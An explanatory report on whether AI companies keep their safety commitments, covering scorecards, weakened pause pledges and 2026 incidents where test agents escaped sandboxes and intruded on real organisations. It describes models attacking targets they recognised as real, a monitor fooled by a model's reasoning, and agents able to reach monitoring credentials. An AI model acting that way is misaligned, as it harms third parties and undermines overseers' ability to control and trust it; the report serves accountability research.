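Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They gave each company one point for each of 30 indicators it met. The average score was 52% according to the paper's October 2025 abstract, but 53.3% according to its results section. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, with four points, or 13.3%, but it had signed a year after the first group and had only five months to publish documents before the cutoff.

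Scores varied just as widely between the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What earned or lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking of AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither received the points automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its model can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
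| Information sharing | 53% | Every company belonged to a suitable forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they share information with the government |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
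| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The result for model weights comes from very few points. Sixteen companies could earn three points each, and together they earned eight of a possible 48. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two each, and Amazon and Google got one each. A chart in the full version of the paper also gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average to 23% and reduce the number of companies at zero to ten.

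The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. The gap is wider between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models. Its six members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. Signing early therefore probably mattered less than being a large developer of frontier models.

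### How one indicator is scored

One of the three points for model weights depends on a "robust insider threat detection program". To score it, Wang and colleagues collected each company's main documents on AI safety and security. They then used an AI search tool to look for anything else the company had done since the start of 2023 that might qualify, and read the pages it found. Two of the four researchers scored every company separately, recording a source and a quotation for each decision, and all four discussed any disagreement. Across the whole study, the two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or about 76%.

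Adobe received a 0 because nothing relevant was found. Amazon also received a 0, because no evidence was found that was specific to its Nova models. Anthropic received a 1 because its safety policy indicated it had an insider risk programme. But it received a 0 on limiting access to model weights, because the policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically saying they applied to the weights.

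Anthropic thus gained one point and lost another because of how it worded one document. Nobody inspected its programme or tested whether it would catch a thief. If 12 companies had such programmes but 11 said nothing about them, the scores would be the same as if only one company had one.

### What such a score can show

A low score can therefore be unfair to a company that doesn't publish what it does. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may be an example from another scorecard. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the tests. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

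A high score can also be too generous. Anthropic makes no audio or image models, so it automatically received four of its 24 points for the watermarking commitment. Without that commitment, its score would fall only from 80% to 77%, but a company with 11 points, four of them automatic, would fall from 37% to 27%. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for good steps that their other conduct worked against. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

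The scores are most useful for the promise to report publicly, because a company can break that promise by publishing nothing. A company that promised to publish its safety evaluations and published none appears to have broken its promise, unless it released no model powerful enough for the promise to apply. For the other commitments, a score of 0 is not evidence of a breach, and a score of 1 does not show that signing the White House commitments changed the company's conduct, since it might have done the same without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show whether they changed their conduct.

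Reviewers who ask how well companies kept their commitments reach harsher conclusions from similar evidence. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Meta and Microsoft paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. The commitment was worded so loosely that these programmes arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the White House text specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

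The scores are now almost two years old, and some practices have improved. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's rewards programme covers catastrophic risks, and that members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about threats. But outsiders still cannot check how well companies protect model weights, the area with the weakest result in 2024. The institute did not try to grade investment in this protection because companies rarely disclose it.

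### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In Seoul, companies also promised to stop if a model became too dangerous. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework must define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company will keep risks below them. If a company cannot keep them there, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

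Under the Seoul text, each company chooses its own thresholds, though it should do so with input from "trusted actors", such as its home government where appropriate. Companies may also change their approach to any of the numbered commitments if they explain the change publicly. The promise to stop is part of a numbered commitment, so a company can argue that the text allows it to drop the promise if it publicly gives its reasons.

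Four more companies later joined the original 16, and the UK government last added signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The March 2025 version listed 12 of the 20 companies as having published one, and the December 2025 version, the latest full count, listed the same 12. Of the other eight, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

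The Future of Life Institute's index has newer information on seven of the signatories. In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework.

Publishing a framework is only part of the promise. In February 2025 the Midas Project reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of it, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from December of that year, lists which elements each framework contained. Its lists give these totals:

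| Element of the Seoul promise | Signatories, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A published framework | 12 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Thresholds and both halting conditions | 6 |

The six companies with all these elements were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR checked only whether a framework contained each element, not how strict it was. Even by that measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down when they would stop. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, four of the six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally.

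### Promises that companies missed or rewrote

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed without a public explanation, and the new version appeared in August.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google called the release experimental and published a short card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. The company replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. The Seoul text promises public reporting but sets no deadline for each release, so both sides could cite it.

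In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute objected that such exceptions let developers apply their rules less strictly when competitors have weaker ones. The institute also reports that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

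Anthropic's revision attracted the most attention because its policy had been the first of its kind. The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

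Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strictest safeguards are now only recommendations. It also has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do.

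Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found the thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to implement some of the planned safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

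The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Whether this was a breach depends on what Anthropic promised. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it may never have been obliged to pause. It also explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires. But a promise to stop is valuable mainly because it should still hold when stopping becomes difficult. If a company can withdraw the promise shortly before then, outsiders cannot rely on it much, even if the company follows every rule about changing it.

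Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, but companies were already competing in 2023, and the original policy did not make the pause depend on what others did. The argument about ambiguous tests is more troubling for thresholds in general. If a model's developer cannot tell whether it has crossed one, outsiders will find it even harder to show that the company broke its promise.

The new policy also adds promises that are easier to check. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It will publicly grade its progress towards safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. Because the company now discloses more, it might score higher on a scorecard based on disclosure, even though it promises less.

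Frequent revisions make a company's promises harder to track. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. Anthropic's list includes three more by the end of May, and METR's *Published company policies* also lists a version 3.4. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most.

### The scorecards of 2026

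The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and could weight the 37 indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six areas, then averaged the six area grades.

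| Company | Score (4.3 is the maximum) | Grade | Previous grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and six companies failed. Mistral has the lowest overall score in the index even though it signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, so signing does not guarantee good practices.

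OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead both this index and Wang and colleagues' study, but a C looks much worse than 83%. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had documented a practice, while the institute's experts judged whether the practice was good enough. A company that publishes a weak test can therefore score well in the study and badly in the index.

The index is also a less direct measure of whether companies keep their promises. Some indicators cover things a company never promised, such as endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and must assume it is true. Because the experts' individual grades are confidential, readers cannot tell from the averages how much the experts disagreed.

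*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines 12 companies’ written frameworks more closely, assessing each against 65 criteria. It publishes the reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 judgements, so a company can see exactly what it would have to change. Like the other scorecards, though, it depends on what the company has written.

### Does a bad reputation change what companies do?

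Companies seem to respond to a public deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the ten days up to the opening of the Paris summit, where governments and journalists could ask about them. After the deadline, METR's list did not change for the rest of 2025. The eight companies without a full framework remained publicly listed but apparently felt little pressure to change. Some may have had few customers who cared, or no models advanced enough to attract attention.

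Companies have also responded to specific criticism. In February and May 2025, unauthorised changes to the instructions that guide xAI's chatbot Grok led it first to censor political content and then to make racially charged statements. After the press reported this, xAI published the instructions and promised to keep them up to date. xAI was still one of only two companies in the index that published such instructions, though the latest update the institute found was from December 2025, six months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a report the next month.

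Google also changed its conduct after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, publishing a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. Criticism from journalists and parliamentarians may have contributed, but so may the EU's documentation rules, which had taken effect that August.

In each of these cases the company could fix the problem by publishing a document, which is easy. There is much less evidence that criticism leads companies to make serious sacrifices. Four leading developers weakened or voided their promises to pause, although they must have expected criticism, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow down or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But all three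 would pause only if their competitors in several countries did too.

The index's grades do not suggest that bad grades lead to improvement. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved, while four got worse and three kept the same grade. The two editions are not fully comparable, because the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and one expert was new. Some companies may also have improved, but more slowly than the experts' expectations rose. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the survey. A company that expects a bad grade may stop cooperating, which would leave the public with less information.

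Meta's better grade is not clear evidence that reputational pressure works either. Meta published a more detailed framework, but the institute notes that several companies did this as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. A company that must soon publish a framework by law has good reason to improve it even if it ignores scorecards.

Companies may respond more to what their competitors do than to criticism. Anthropic says its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months, but governments were also pressing for such policies at the time. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul commitments. If companies do follow each other's example, each one that drops its promise to pause also makes it easier for the others to drop theirs.

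Scorecards may also work indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index that grades technology companies on human rights. Kogen interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. On this view, a bad grade matters mainly because journalists, legislators or large customers can act on it.

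Researchers could test the direct effect of publicity with the 780 judgements on safety frameworks. They would privately send every company its suggested improvements, publicise a random half of the suggestions, and count how many from each half the companies had adopted a year later. Laws and competition would affect both halves equally, so any large difference would probably come from the publicity. The test would still count only changes to published documents, which a company can improve without changing what it does.

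## Can outsiders detect and trace a breach by an AI company?

Outsiders who read only a company's safety documents may miss a broken promise. A series of accidents in 2026 showed how much they can learn in other ways. During tests of their hacking ability, AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI left the exercise and entered the systems of real organisations. All four companies signed the White House accord that September, promising controls to prevent this. The accidents happened before the signing, so they did not break the accord, but they offer some evidence of whether anyone would notice if a company broke it.

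### Who noticed the accidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases involving its Claude models. In each case, Claude was doing an exercise in which it had to find a secret hidden on a practice machine. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a mistake in a test environment from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers.

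Anthropic searched for such cases only after another company's accident. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. On 23 July Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 24 July it found three intrusions, the earliest dating from April. It contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third.

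Anthropic's search also missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR's review therefore had an effect before it started, because Anthropic had to look at records its own search had skipped.

Meta learned of its case from Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026), published by CNN, reports that Meta confirmed the intrusion on 5 August, after the news site The Information had reported it, and promised a "full retrospective". *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague". The AI-generated summaries in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents give conflicting accounts of the harm.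 *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026) records no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) records changes to the victim's systems and counts them as harm.

Google took the longest to acknowledge its intrusions publicly. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that the company had decided it did not need to tell the public.

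| | Anthropic, first three cases | Anthropic, fourth case | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | From April 2026 | January 2026 | May 2026, according to press reports | May 2026 |
| Who found it | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic, in August | Irregular, which told Meta | Irregular, which told Google in late July |
| When the public learned | 30 July | September | 5 August | 18 September |
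| Who told the victims | Anthropic | Anthropic | Irregular says it made sure they knew | Google |
| Outside confirmation | Irregular confirmed the cause; METR agreed to investigate | METR agreed to investigate | Irregular confirmed the cause | Irregular confirmed the cause |

Irregular's account is weak evidence, since it made the mistake and works for the companies concerned. In August it published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which it said it had timed to follow comments from "all relevant customers". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had commented by then, but Google, which Irregular had told weeks earlier, had not, so a reader of the post would have had no reason to suspect that a fourth company was involved. Irregular also did not give the total number of incidents. The computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that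 "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

Outsiders also cannot easily ask the victims. Anthropic declined to identify the companies its models had entered, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Meta did not name its victim. The developers have good reason to withhold names, because naming a company with weak security invites more attacks, but withholding them leaves the developers as almost the only source on how much harm they did.

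A company can report its own incidents honestly and still be wrong about them. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in how its models behave, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September, after experiments and a closer reading of the records, it withdrew this explanation and concluded that Claude had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. Outsiders could not have corrected the July account because they did not have the records. Anthropic has since published the full record of the case it found most worrying, so outsiders can now check that record.

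### Which model, whose operation and whose fault

Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion that OpenAI had caused by accident, but could not tell whose system was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous system running on an unknown model. By then, the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the system's actions and reported the intrusion to the police as an apparent crime.

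OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the breach by comparing their records. On 19 July, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate some of its own test agents. The next day, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports a delay of roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation.

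This evidence is much stronger than what usually supports a public attribution, because each side held information that the other could verify. Obtaining it required OpenAI to come forward. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so Hugging Face had no known behaviour to compare with the intruder's.

An outsider who identifies the model involved in an incident must still establish who was operating it and, separately, who is responsible. The table separates these questions for four cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported one of them on 4 August, an incident in its own work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

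| Case | Which model acted | Who was operating it | Who might be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, in an internal test | OpenAI |
| Tests with Irregular's environments | Models from four developers | The developer or Irregular, depending on the test | The developer, Irregular or both |
| AISI's test | Claude Mythos 5 | AISI, as a user of the model | AISI, for how it ran the test; Anthropic, for how the model behaved |
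| Spying campaign, 2025 | Claude | Attackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | The attackers and any government behind them; Anthropic, if its safeguards were inadequate |

Responsibility is hardest to assign in the second row. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic attributed its cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular and said it would fix the problems as if the responsibility were its own. Sabin quotes an unnamed source as saying that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that one badly configured test environment raises questions about managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of four models would raise questions about what AI can do.

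Irregular, the supplier, made the attacks possible, but Anthropic's later findings about the models it had trained make it harder to blame Irregular alone. When Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the worst incident and added evidence that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway.

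Contracts can divide the cost between a developer and its tester, but the victims never signed them. Criminal laws against hacking usually require that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to prove if no person chose the target. Civil claims often depend on whether a company took reasonable care, and a court needs internal records to judge that. Journalists and people who compile scorecards cannot demand those records, but a subpoena can compel a company to produce them. In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face intrusion, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

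### When the developer accuses somebody else

In the accidents, the companies reported their own intrusions. Their basic admission is easy to believe because a company gains little by inventing an intrusion of its own, though it may be tempted to play down the harm. In November 2025, by contrast, Anthropic blamed someone else, a Chinese state-sponsored group, for the spying campaign carried out with Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the discovery to mid-September and calls the group GTG-1002.

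Anthropic had something to gain from this account, because it drew attention to its model's power and its own vigilance. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that the company described the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Many security specialists were sceptical, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, which summarises an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had published none of the internet addresses or malicious files that other defenders could have searched for in their own systems. Without them, rival security companies could not check whether the campaign matched a group they already knew.

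The criticism does not show that Anthropic was wrong. The company had seen the attackers' instructions to Claude, but its report made several claims that need different evidence. An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could confirm that somebody used Claude as the report described. The victims could confirm the break-ins by comparing records with Anthropic, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI. Neither could easily confirm that the attackers worked for the Chinese government, because a person's instructions to a model do not show who that person works for.

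Anthropic has continued to publish such cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The company therefore decides which cases the public hears about and how much of the evidence outsiders see.

### Activity logs and agent identifiers

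A log of an agent's activity records what the agent did and when, which model it used and whose instructions it was following. An identifier is a label that the agent attaches to its requests to other computers, like a number plate. A victim that finds the identifier in its own records can ask the company that issued it to check the log and find the account or test behind the agent.

An identifier might have worked well in the tests that used Irregular's environments, since the models reached the internet by an open path and were not trying to hide. A victim that found strange activity in its records could have known the same day whom to call. But an identifier only helps if the victim notices the activity, and the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

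Identifiers are less useful against agents that evade controls. An intruder that logs in with stolen credentials appears in the victim's records as their owner. Criminals can also remove the identifier, or run a freely downloadable model that never had one. A website could refuse visitors without an identifier, but this would also block many legitimate programs.

Logs have a different weakness, which is their size. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer that runs 50,000 simulations should expect about five incidents, and the chance of at least one is more than 99%.

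Rare events are also easy to miss in a sample. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched. If an outside auditor reads a randomly chosen share s of the runs, the chance of finding at least one of the six is about:

1 − (1 − s)⁶

An auditor who reads 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of finding any of the incidents. A 95% chance would require reading 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. That is too many to read by hand, so auditors need software to search them, and the software makes mistakes. Anthropic tested one of its new monitors, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning, on the records of the incidents. The monitor missed the worst one because it accepted Claude's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Anthropic says its monitors that block actions in real time catch this behaviour reliably.

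The company whose conduct is in question usually keeps the log needed to trace a breach, and an escaped agent may be able to reach it too. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. An agent with such access might be able to tamper with the log, so it is safer if someone keeps a copy that neither the agent nor its operators can change.

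### Duties to report

Google could choose whether to tell the public, and a legal duty to report would remove that choice. If Google had been given 15 days to report, starting on 31 July, its report would have been due on 15 August, a month before it confirmed the intrusions.

California's SB 53 sets that deadline, but only for a narrow class of events. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's accident might fit that description. The intrusions in the tests with Irregular's environments probably meet neither condition, because nobody has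 reported injuries and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's admission, cites the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models were taking a structured test, so the bill might not require a developer to report a similar intrusion. Some exception makes sense, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting every instance, but it could end when a model touches a system that belongs to somebody else.

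Companies can also report to a regulator in confidence, which suits those that fear lawsuits or want to protect a victim. In Irregular's case, the public learned of the developers' accidents in separate announcements over seven weeks, and for a while the accidents looked like unrelated failures. A regulator that had all the reports by early August would have seen Irregular's name in each and could have warned its other customers.

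Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge the companies. The Record notes that neither Irregular nor its customers have said publicly whether they informed regulators, so outsiders can't tell whether they filed confidential reports under the EU's code of practice or filed none. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the number of reports, the type of incident and how long each company took, without naming victims. AISI's report on its own incident went further. According to The Record, it named the models, gave the number and times of the incidents and committed the institute to an independent review.

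A reporting deadline does not help if the company does not know what happened. Anthropic did not discover its January intrusion until August, so a 15-day reporting period would have started seven months late. A duty to report therefore works only if companies are also required to look for incidents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can look at records the company has not selected for publication. OpenAI used outside help after the Hugging Face accident. The security company CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated why the models had behaved as they did and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their report is more useful for accountability than CrowdStrike's work because OpenAI's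 lawyers did not decide what went into it.

Both companies then made longer arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (a safety lab), Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for examining models).

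| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

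On paper, METR has the stronger position at Anthropic. An evaluator with an employee's access can follow up any clue it finds, whereas one with an agreed scope may be unable to pursue clues outside it. "Confidential information" could also cover most of what a company knows. OpenAI's advantage is that it uses four organisations, which are less likely than one to miss a problem, or to keep quiet about it to preserve their access. Anthropic works with other evaluators too, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

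Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR can embarrass the company by publishing its findings, or by leaving and explaining why, but it cannot order anyone to do anything.

METR has already used access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, found that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI that was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which readers could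 not have known from that report alone.

Readers of METR's assessment still have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and a safety evaluator should not want to speed up the race. But even a "narrow" redaction can remove the evidence a sceptic would most like to see.

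One of the commitments in Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Without the redacted evidence, outsiders cannot judge for themselves whether the acceleration METR measured would have been enough to meet the threshold.

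This is still considerably better than relying on a company's word alone. METR has seen the evidence, said publicly that much of it is missing, and contradicted the company that gave it access. As a further safeguard, someone other than the company could settle disputes about redactions. A regulator could read the full version and confirm that the cuts do not change the conclusion.

### Staff who speak out

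Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does. In the Paris Call, some governments have promised them secure channels for reporting problems. SB 53 already protects staff who work on the most serious risks. AI developers must not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, and large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

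The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a real confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would have to see the messages and the rules, and know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the rules. OpenAI could hardly publish the messages without disclosing the information it says it wanted to protect, but a court or regulator could read them in private.

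SB 53 might not have helped the three even if what they told METR concerned a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to private evaluators such as METR. Legislators could extend the protection to reports made to approved evaluators. Companies could also promise by contract not to punish staff for answering an evaluator's questions. Without such protection, staff may be afraid to explain the company's records, even to an evaluator with access to all of them.

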